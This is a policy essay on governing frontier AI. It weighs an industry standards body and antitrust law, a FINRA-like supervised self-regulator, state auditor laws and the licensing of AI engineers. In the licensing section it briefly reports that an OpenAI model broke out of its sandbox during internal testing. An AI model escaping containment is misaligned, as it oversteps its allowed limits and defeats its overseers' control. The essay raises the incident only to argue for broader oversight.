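Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines under the accord, which remains nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan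 (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Unless SAFA starts very soon, the companies will hire their auditors before it has certified any.

### The charge of forming a cartel

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of using safety as cover to form a "cartel". He agreed that AI needs guardrails. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his blog post: "The dispute is over who writes them". He wrote that it is also over who takes part and whose interests the rules protect.

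A cartel usually means a group of competitors who agree to fix prices or limit supply. Gomez's complaint is closer to the one Leland, and Shaked and Sutton, made about professions, that existing members set entry standards which keep out competitors. Certification takes lawyers, security teams and technical staff. The largest developers already have them, as Axios pointed out, while a start-up would have to hire them before it had much to sell.

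Hassabis had partly answered the objection that such a body would be a cartel in July. His plan exempts every model below the frontier, so most start-ups and universities would have nothing to certify. Any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model, and open-source developers would have seats on the board. 李 reports that under the early plans for SAFA, Meta and most open-source developers would probably also be outside the first round of assessments. The rules would then apply at first mainly to SAFA's own founders, which would be unusual for a cartel.

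However, the exemption depends on where the body sets the threshold, and AI progress makes that hard to decide. If the threshold stays where it is, ordinary companies will cross it within a few years and have to pay for certification. If the body raises it as models improve, small companies stay exempt, but so do models with abilities that the body considered dangerous a year or two earlier. Hassabis wanted regular updates to keep pace with AI capabilities, which would help competitors like Cohere more than they would help people worried about cheap copies of last year's most dangerous model.

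Even a rule that applies equally to everyone can favour the body's founders. Hassabis proposes that developers work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for all users at once, but an open-source developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. This difference is a real safety problem, but a rule that addressed it would also hurt the founders' open-source competitors. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the founders had adopted such a rule to improve safety or to hurt those competitors.

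Gomez has an interest of his own, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticised. But his question about who gets to participate is fair, and nobody has answered it for SAFA. The companies had not settled its membership rules in September.

### Antitrust law

In the United States, a similar charge could end up in court under the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so the parties cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the damage. A promise among competitors not to make a certain product is usually illegal *per se*, so courts might treat a promise among AI developers not to make dangerous models the same way.

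O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, imagined AI engineers agreeing, through a professional code of ethics, not to build unsafe AI. He argued that a court might judge their agreement under the rule of reason, and drew three conditions for this from Supreme Court cases about the professions: a professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect prices or output, and it must address a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge what they are buying.

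Two of the cases show roughly where the Court draws the line. In 1975 it struck down a minimum fee schedule for Virginia lawyers, but said in a footnote that a profession may sometimes deserve different treatment from a business. In 1999 it gave full rule-of-reason review to a Californian dental association's limits on advertising low prices, partly because patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work. O'Keefe thought his engineers' promise resembled the dentists' limits, because engineers know far better than their customers whether an AI system is safe.

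He was careful to claim only that the argument was plausible, and a case about the American Medical Association shows why. The association had told doctors not to associate professionally with chiropractors, whose methods it considered unscientific. In 1983 a federal appeals court decided that this rule should not be treated as illegal *per se*, but the association still lost the case in 1987.

The most awkward precedent is a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would tempt engineers into cheap and dangerous work. The Court called this kind of reasoning "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". O'Keefe noted that the engineers' defence closely resembles the argument that a race between AI developers leads them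 to neglect safety. That argument is one of the main reasons for having a shared body, so SAFA's founders might be unable to use their best justification in court.

SAFA also fits O'Keefe's conditions badly. Its founders are companies, whereas he was writing about a professional body of engineers. A slowdown of the sort Hassabis mentioned would come much closer to limiting output than a promise not to build a defective product would. Only benefits to customers count under the rule of reason, and O'Keefe makes clear that danger to the wider public is not the relevant market failure. But a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help would mostly kill people who had never bought the model.

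The companies might do better to defend SAFA as an ordinary standards organisation. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that most lower courts apply the rule of reason to private product standards. It thought that safety standards could help competition if they rested on objective expert judgement and the procedures kept members with a financial interest from biasing them. The defendant, a maker of steel conduit (the tubing that protects electrical wires), had instead joined its allies in packing a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. A SAFA board with an independent majority would therefore help the companies in court as well as answer Gomez.

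Government backing can offer stronger protection, because the Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not stop a state from restricting competition when it acts as a regulator. North Carolina's dental board tried to rely on this immunity. The board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When non-dentists began offering cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained, mostly about the prices, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling them to stop.

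In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the board was not immune from antitrust law. A board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not work in the same market, must review the substance of the board's decisions, and must have the power to veto or change them. The possibility of review is not enough. The dissenters argued that the board was part of the state, whoever sat on it.

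The dental board had a state law behind it and still lost. SAFA, as its founders now plan it, would have neither a law nor a supervisor, so it could not claim this immunity. Congress could give it a special exemption, but the companies chose self-regulation because Washington had not acted.

SAFA could be legal without immunity, but its members would have to defend its rules like any other agreement between competitors. They could probably defend rules on incident reports, common tests and qualifications for auditors, which leave each company free to release what it likes. A ban on releasing models that fail the tests, or an agreed slowdown, would be much riskier legally, but these measures would do the most to relieve the pressure to cut corners.

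## The case for self-regulation under a government supervisor

A private standards body would struggle to stop its members from releasing dangerous models, because members could leave and a court might treat the ban as an illegal agreement between competitors. Congress could deal with both problems by making membership compulsory and giving a public agency the power to approve the body's rules and overrule its decisions. American brokerage firms have worked under this kind of supervised self-regulation for decades.

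### How FINRA works

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, the Harvard law student Mark Thomas (2026) explains the system and argues for copying it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has governed US financial markets through self-regulatory organizations (SROs) since 1934. A company can choose between stock exchanges with different rules when it lists its shares, but a brokerage firm and all its registered representatives must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) before they can trade securities. Nobody can therefore avoid a fine by resigning from FINRA and continuing to trade. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

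FINRA writes the day-to-day rules for brokers, such as how to treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. The SEC currently requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. FINRA also needs the SEC's approval for any substantial new rule, after a period of public comment, and this process often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but for the next 60 days the public can comment on them and the SEC can reverse them.

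FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. If it finds that a broker cheated customers, it can impose a fine, order repayment, or suspend or permanently bar the broker from the business. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own cases, so it may still penalize a firm that FINRA treats leniently.

### Thomas's design for AI

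Thomas would have Congress create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The thresholds could depend on computing power, revenue and research spending. He would make the Frontier Model Forum the SRO. The Forum is the developers' existing joint body, and it includes most of the leading companies but has no legal power over them. It would oversee catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and leave job losses and copyright to others.

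Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Safety researchers on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules. Because its members would fund it, the SRO could offer market salaries, which government offices usually cannot. The rules might require each company to test for a minimum period before release or to spend a minimum share of its revenue on safety.

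Thomas thinks this arrangement would keep up with AI better than a statute could. Congress would only need to set the structure, and the SRO could replace an outdated test through the fast procedure for minor changes. He also expects compulsory membership to stop developers from competing by cutting corners.

He gives the example of a developer whose model scores above the SRO's threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must run specified further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, it must add safeguards or keep the model off the market. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the SRO can suspend the model and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the SRO does nothing, the agency itself can sue to suspend the model, but only if Congress has given it the same independent enforcement power as the SEC.

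That last power matters because, in the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, an SRO polices its members just enough to keep the government from intervening. The SRO's strictness therefore depends on what the agency would do in its place. If the agency never sued, the SRO would have little reason to suspend anything.

The case also assumes that the first test works. In July 2026, three former officials and policy experts warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models quickly score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them, and a certificate may describe a system that its developer has since changed. Outside testers also depend on the companies for access, which they get one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A statute could at least fix the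 access problem by requiring members to open their models to the SRO.

### The administration's plan

In the summer of 2026 the US government looked as if it might try something similar. In June it had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought these interventions were excessive. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), officials wanted the proposed body to satisfy both AI companies frustrated by an inconsistent approach and Wall Street firms afraid of cyberattacks. Both industries would have had a larger part in setting the standards. By 20 July the plan had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it.

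The body was to report to the SEC, which is an odd supervisor for tests of biological risk. The likely reason, according to Kahn, is that no other federal agency is expressly allowed by law to hand powers to SROs and supervise their work. But that authority comes from securities law, so an executive order probably could not have forced AI developers to join. The plan also left open what tests the body would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

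*US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that progress on the draft executive order had stalled by 28 August. The accord that six companies signed at the White House a month later kept self-regulation but left out the supervisor. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main terms: "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

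Before the accord came out, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). The one-page document contains none, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. But a committee without legal powers could not supervise it as the SEC supervises FINRA.

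### Private verifiers and competing regulators

Other proposals keep a role for the government but rely on several private bodies instead of one. Thomas argues that each proposal starts to resemble an SRO once its supporters fill in the details, but this argument is only partly convincing.

In a "regulatory market", the government organises an expert group that sets mandatory standards and licenses private auditors. A developer needs an auditor's approval before it can deploy a model. The expert group sets only the outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and the auditors decide how to test for them. Thomas objects that the group could not know whether the auditors' results were valid without running its own tests, which would duplicate their work. But it could repeat a random sample of the tests, as a tax office checks only some returns. A more serious problem is that developers would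 choose their own auditors and might prefer lenient ones. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only if the expert group caught it often enough.

"Private governance" lets developers choose whether to join a private governing body certified by the government. Those that join get protection from some lawsuits. If one member has a safety lapse, the government can withdraw the body's certification, and every member loses its protection. Developers therefore have a reason to join a strict body and to watch each other.

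Thomas doubts that this would work for bodies with very few members, because peer pressure would be weak. Gehrig and Jost's result about small groups suggests the opposite. But a body with two or three members could hardly risk expelling its largest. Developers could also threaten to move to a competing body, which brokers cannot do to FINRA.

California has enacted a more modest version of the idea. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. The law sets up a system for designating private auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI as "independent verification organisations". The California Assembly's *SB 813* analysis, which predates the final vote, describes two kinds of audit, one checking that a model complies with state law and the other assessing it against "an advanced safety standard".

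A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that California would end up with its own standards.

The original attraction for developers was protection from lawsuits. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill in which certification might have shielded a developer from lawsuits over a certified model. In April, Thomas still described liability benefits as part of the bill. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the signed law without mentioning this protection. If legislators removed it,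 developers have much less reason to volunteer for an audit. Illinois instead requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia. Thomas criticised SB 813 for giving AI companies no direct part in setting standards and so losing their knowledge. By Rollin's test, excluding the companies could be an advantage, at least for decisions about how much risk the public should bear. Companies can give technical evidence to a standards committee without having a vote.

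### FINRA's record

Supporters of this model can cite nearly a century of experience, though some of it counts against them. Prices on the Nasdaq stock market used to move in eighths of a dollar. A 1994 study by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as one-eighth or three-eighths. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more per share, at investors' expense. When newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest stocks began to quote odd eighths almost at once. Brokerage firms later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

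The National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became part of FINRA, owned Nasdaq and was responsible for policing it. It had access to the same price data as the two economists. Thomas notes that the SEC responded to the scandal by requiring more diverse governing boards, with seats for the public.

Bernard Madoff's fraud went on for much longer. When the FBI arrested him in December 2008, his clients' statements showed roughly $65 billion, most of which did not exist. Madoff was a former chairman of Nasdaq, and FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage firm for years. In FINRA's defense, he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which was outside its jurisdiction but within the SEC's. The SEC's inspector general later counted six substantive complaints to the agency about Madoff since 1992. A supervisor helps only if it notices what the SRO has missed,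 and here the SEC missed the fraud as well. FINRA created a whistleblower office after the scandal.

More recent complaints are about leniency. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which would warn investors away from them. Kahn reports that it didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting used public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to brokers from expelled firms to identify at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have received the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it isn't a neutral judge, and 13 is less than half a percent of FINRA's membership. Still, the label exists for firms like these. The threat of it may have persuaded some firms to improve, but it can't have warned investors that year because FINRA didn't use it.

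Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. For an AI developer that earns billions of dollars a year, suspending a model would probably be a much stronger deterrent than any fine its competitors would agree to write into the rules.

Thomas replies that a new SRO could learn from FINRA's mistakes. For example, its founding statute could require more openness and bar it from spending the fines it collects, a practice that gives FINRA a conflict of interest. He adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared SROs with the alternatives and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the known weaknesses. This is useful evidence, although the SEC has its own reason to prefer SROs, since it would otherwise have to examine thousands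 of brokerages itself.

Thomas responds to the danger that the industry will control its regulator by saying that this can happen under any system. He argues that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would bring that influence into a formal, public process. He is probably right that some of it would become easier to see. But companies with seats on an SRO's board could still lobby the agency, Congress and the White House, so the SRO would give them an additional way to influence policy.

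FINRA's failures have mostly cost investors money. A self-regulatory organization for AI would be responsible for risks of harm that no settlement could repair, so showing that it would do as well as FINRA isn't enough.

### A dozen powerful members

Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, which he thinks has some advantages. The SEC's commissioners struggle to keep track of rule changes from many organisations, and a man like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. An agency that watched twelve companies could give each far more attention. Thomas is also less worried that existing members would use the rules to keep out competitors, because a company that can spend billions on training a model can afford to comply.

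The number of members also changes the balance of power between an SRO and the firms it regulates. FINRA has about 3,000 members, so if fees were equal, each would pay around $430,000 of its $1.3 billion budget. In an SRO with twelve equal members, each would pay more than 8 percent of the budget. If FINRA expels a firm, most of the firm's customers will find another broker within weeks. If an AI SRO suspended a leading developer's main model, it would disrupt every business that relied on that model, and the developer's lawyers would surely use that disruption to argue against the suspension.

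Large members also have access to people above the regulator, while few brokers could get a president to listen to a complaint about FINRA. Gold reported that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against a standards body before one existed.

Thomas's remedies are strong independent representation on the board, protection for whistleblowers and an agency that is willing to intervene. Under his plan each company has a seat, so if there were twelve companies, the board would need thirteen independent directors for an independent majority. Those directors would have to understand frontier AI without depending on the companies that employ most of the experts. FINRA's public governors already outnumber its industry representatives, but the Council on Foreign Relations essay describes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities.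 With only a dozen large employers in the field, a director's next job could easily be at a member company.

The essay recommends that no AI company's money pay for the specifications that define a "safe" model, though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. It compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Thomas's SRO would not meet this condition because it depends on members' fees for everything.

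An SRO for frontier AI would also need more secrecy than FINRA does. A test that reveals how a model could help with a biological attack produces information that the government will want to classify, and an SRO with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. That secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to know whether the SRO was doing its job.

### The constitutional limit

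The Constitution limits how much power Congress could give a private SRO. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas raises this problem in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He accepts that the government lacks expertise and moves slowly, and considers this a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority. But he calls the argument incomplete because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

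The main barrier is the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from letting private parties make binding rules for others without government control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working conditions for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court reasoned that the producers could help because the commission remained in charge.

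A recent dispute about horse racing shows how much control a court may require. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety and anti-doping rules for racehorses. The Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject the rules but not freely rewrite them, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that this was too little control. Congress promptly gave the commission the power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023. Appeals courts later disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers.

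Thomas accounts for the doctrine by giving his agency the final say over both rules and enforcement. This protects the SRO in court but weakens his claim that it would act quickly. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities through an expedited procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A court could treat an emergency suspension the same way if it threatened to put an AI developer out of business. The agency would then have to review a difficult technical judgement within days, even though it delegated such judgements because it lacked the expertise to make them.

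A supervisor with real control also brings politics into the SRO. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore dismiss the officials who supervised an AI SRO if they blocked a model the president liked or approved one from a company the president disliked. The June export controls gave developers some reason to worry about how a government might use such power.

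Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the way international accounting standards developed. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write them, which operated as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. From 2001 the standard-setting board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

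A similar board for AI would be harder for a president to control, but US law would also limit its powers. If no agency can change the board's rules, Congress probably can't make them binding automatically. A legislature or agency would have to adopt them, as governments did with the accounting standards. The rules may have a more modest use in California, where the state's designated auditors could assess models against them if the state accepted them as an "advanced safety standard".

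## The case for licensing AI engineers instead of companies

A private standards authority and a supervised SRO would both have companies as members. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, would put the duty to the public on individual engineers instead. She argues that AI companies are racing for profit and that governments are too slow and lack the expertise to write good technical rules for them. Lawsuits against technology companies rarely succeed. The engineers know how the systems work, and she believes many of them want to do good, but their employers reward them for speed.

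Sharma opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced during the pandemic to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course. One review tested 62 of them and found none fit for clinical use. Some developers had built, tested and deployed a tool within four weeks. Sharma blames basic engineering errors and the decision to sell unfinished products to desperate hospitals. She argues that if the engineers had needed a licence, such errors would have been malpractice, and the engineers would have been more cautious.

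### The licence, the code and the board

Few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics, and Sharma would start by making such courses a condition of accreditation. Congress would then require anyone building commercial AI products to hold a federal licence. A licensing board would set the entry requirements and decide which work counts as AI engineering. She suggests drawing half the board's members from outside the practising profession.

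The board and professional associations would write a code of ethics and detailed practice guidelines. Sharma's model for the guidelines is the American Psychiatric Association's manual for diagnosing mental disorders, which thousands of experts spent six years drafting, trying out and exposing to public criticism. A guide to testing frontier models that took six years to write would be obsolete by the time it came out. Sharma also wants engineers to write the rules because they can update them quickly, but she would probably have to give up some of the manual's thoroughness to get that speed.

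Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the rules. The board could impose penalties ranging from probation or a fine to loss of the licence. Sharma concedes that medical boards have often been slow and lenient, so she suggests that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards.

People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with her. The jury would have to judge her by her profession's customary practice, as described by experts. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides for itself what reasonable care would have been, and it may conclude that a whole trade is careless. The malpractice standard protects a careful engineer who has bad luck, but it also means that skipping a test is not malpractice if the whole profession skips it.

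Rollin's bargain is more demanding, because it holds professionals to what an informed public would want, not to what their colleagues usually do. Sharma comes close to the opposite view when she writes that policymakers should defer to experts "on questions of right and wrong". Her lay board members partly make up for this, but on an equally split board they could not outvote the engineers on how much risk the public should bear.

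### An engineer told to skip a test

Suppose the guidelines require a two-week test of whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor is about to launch, and a manager tells the engineer in charge to skip the test.

If a manager tells an unlicensed engineer to skip a test, she can object, but the manager can give the job to someone else. A licensed engineer can reply that skipping the test would be malpractice and could end her career. Sharma (2023) calls this a "trump card on development decisions" in *Setting a Higher Bar*, a shorter version of the argument. That is a little strong, since a licence alone does not stop the company from firing her. But her replacement would also need a licence, and would risk losing it by skipping the test.

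If the engineer gives in and approves the release, a colleague can report her to the board. Losing her licence would bar her from the same work at every other company. If somebody then uses the model in an attack, the victims can sue her, and the records the guidelines require her to keep will help them show what went wrong. Her employer could also be liable for making her break the rules. Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give the company another reason not to pressure her.

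The licence is less useful if the guidelines don't mention the test an engineer thinks is needed. She may be convinced that a new kind of model needs a new kind of test, but her manager can probably find another licensed engineer who honestly disagrees. This would happen often in frontier AI development.

### Why one refusal achieves little

An engineer who refuses alone may lose her job without changing the product. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, call this a social dilemma: society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but people don't because each would lose too much by doing so. The three researchers report that developers often ask them at conferences whether to risk their jobs over work they consider unethical.

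Suppose, for illustration, that ten engineers could do the work and one refuses. If each of the other nine independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all nine refuse is 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent. The first engineer will therefore usually lose her job without stopping the work, even though most of her colleagues would refuse too. If the fear of losing a licence raised each colleague's chance of refusing to 99 percent, the chance that all nine refuse would be 91 percent. A code can solve this problem, but only if it binds almost everyone who could do the work. It would probably need a statute behind it, because a private pledge would bind only those who signed it and might also break antitrust law.

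Strümke and colleagues would therefore make a licence compulsory for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. They say companies face a similar dilemma, since a cautious company can lose out to its rivals. In their view, solving the developers' dilemma also solves the companies', because no company could find staff to build the unethical version of a product.

Licensing engineers would work only where the licence is required, and a rival in a country without licensing could hire whomever it liked. The law could also require every company to run a test, so that no manager could lawfully order an engineer to skip it. Strümke and colleagues expect companies to look for loopholes in such a law, and they think some grey areas will always need the judgement of the people doing the work. This is a good reason to have a professional code as well as legislation, as they recommend, though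 they admit that professional codes may have less effect than they hope.

### The dispute over software engineers

In June 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. Speed, a former director of the state's engineering board, explained the scheme in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999). Engineering licences exist to protect public health, safety and welfare, and he thought some software work, such as programming the controls of machines and power systems, was clearly engineering. There was no suitable exam yet, so applicants needed nine references and at least 16 years of experience, or 12 with an accredited engineering degree.

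The Texas board asked the two main computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it develop an exam. In May 1999 the ACM decided to oppose licensing as premature. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column in Communications of the ACM explaining the ACM council's reasons, reports that the Texas board wanted to assure public safety, but an ACM panel had concluded that no existing test could do so. Engineers had no equivalent of a building code for programs. Some panel members hoped that licensing would help the field to mature, but the council thought the likely harm outweighed any benefit. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely associated with licensing.

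Before it withdrew, the ACM also set up a task force on software that could endanger lives, chaired by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Its members unanimously rejected licensing, and the two chairs explained why in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM. Some of the objections were to the existing system. For example, the first engineering exam covered chemistry and fluid mechanics, and examiners took about three years to update a test. The task force also worried that juries and insurers, not engineers, would decide what good practice was.

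Their most damaging objection was that consultants would need a licence but almost nobody who wrote safety-critical software would, because nearly every state exempts engineers who work only for their employer.

The results in Texas supported this. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, written by two Rice professors and published in Communications of the ACM, found that after four years licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked the professors about it, and its only effect at Rice was that they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

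A national licensing exam for software engineers was introduced in 2013. It had 81 candidates in five sittings, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), and the examiners dropped it after April 2019. One examiner explained that it is hard to get people to take an exam if state boards aren't regulating the profession. IEEE-USA says many competent software engineers were also unprepared for the general engineering exam they had to pass first.

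This history is a warning against licences that exempt company employees, but it has little bearing on Sharma's proposal for a compulsory licence that covers them. The ACM, however, doubted that any test could show that an engineer builds safe systems, and that doubt applies at least as strongly to frontier models. Sharma replies that a profession can forbid the worst practices before it knows how to guarantee good results, and that the field's immaturity is a reason to begin licensing.

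Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, is more sceptical. He would start with strict liability, under which whoever builds an AI system pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. He argues that society can accept discouraging some AI work because AI is not yet an essential service, and that courts could move to a malpractice standard later for questions on which experts still disagree. The first part of that argument has weakened as more people have come to depend on AI. But strict liability has one clear advantage over malpractice, which is that a developer could not escape it by showing that everyone else had skipped the same test.

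### Who would need a licence

Knight and Leveson asked whether a software licence should cover designers, coders, testers and project managers, or even somebody who uses a spreadsheet. Sharma faces the same question about AI engineering. She is sure training a model counts, but leaves the board to decide whether compiling the training data or testing the model does. A narrow definition would let companies move work to people without licences, while a broad one would cover thousands of people who have little influence over whether a model is safe.

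Sharma would also exempt research laboratories and open-source communities because they do not sell a service to the public. This would leave a serious gap in the oversight of frontier developers. The OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox was still in internal testing, and a company could describe much of its most dangerous work as research. The board would have to cover the training and testing of the most capable models, whether or not the developer planned to sell them.

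### One signature for the work of hundreds

The easiest way to narrow the definition is to license only the person who approves the finished product. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines similarly suggested in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (2020) that an accredited "AI Architect" should certify a company's product and answer for it personally.

Structural engineers already work this way. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and he argued afterwards that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed and found that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, including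 its training data and safety tests.

Licensing engineers settles who is responsible, but it makes the social dilemma worse. A company that needs only one signature can ask any licence holder for it. If a thousand people hold the right licence and 99 percent of them would refuse to approve an untested model, about ten would still sign. The board would have to catch and punish those ten, because the others' refusals would no longer stop the release.

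The AI engineer signing off on a frontier model would also know less than a structural engineer, who can check a design against established rules about loads and materials. Nobody can check a frontier model that way, so the AI engineer would have to rely on test results. If the model contributed to a disaster, neither her savings nor her insurance would come close to paying for the harm, so the company would have to remain liable as well.

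AI models now write most of the code at the leading developers, which is another reason to require a licensed engineer's signature on certain decisions instead of licensing every engineer. When an engineer refuses to do something, her manager may be able to give the work to a model, which has no licence to lose, instead of finding a willing colleague. Her refusal then loses most of its force. A required signature would still bind the company, because an engineer's seal has always covered other people's work. But the engineer who signs can't read everything the models produce, and may have to use other models to check it. The law would need to name the decisions that require her approval, such as starting a large training run or giving staff access to a new model, and give her enough time to investigate.

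### Whether licensing would protect insiders

Sharma accepts that professions often use licences to keep people out. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and states on average require ten times as many days of training for cosmetologists as for emergency medical technicians. Requiring an accredited degree could similarly keep competent engineers out of AI, since Knight and Leveson noted that many competent software engineers have no computer science degree.

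She argues that licensing people is still better for competition than licensing companies, because engineers can take their licences with them and start rival firms. This is probably true of firms that build products on existing models. But a new frontier developer needs billions of dollars for computing power, and a founder's licence would do little to help raise that money.

Lenient discipline may be the bigger danger. Licensing boards in other occupations are made up largely of fellow practitioners. Rebecca Allensworth's *The Licensing Racket* found that these boards frequently protect the careers of "manifestly dangerous and incompetent providers", according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. The lay members, more open disciplinary process and outside enforcement that Sharma proposes would help. But most of the engineers on the board would work for the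 same few companies whose orders the licence is supposed to let them refuse.

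## The case for direct public regulation

A standards body, a supervised SRO and a licensing board would all let people who build AI systems, or the companies that employ them, write some of the rules. Opponents of any such licence want the state to write and enforce the rules itself. They argue that only elected bodies are entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. They also argue that a state can learn enough about AI to regulate it competently, which would remove Rollin's reason for letting professions regulate themselves.

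### Who may accept a risk for everyone else

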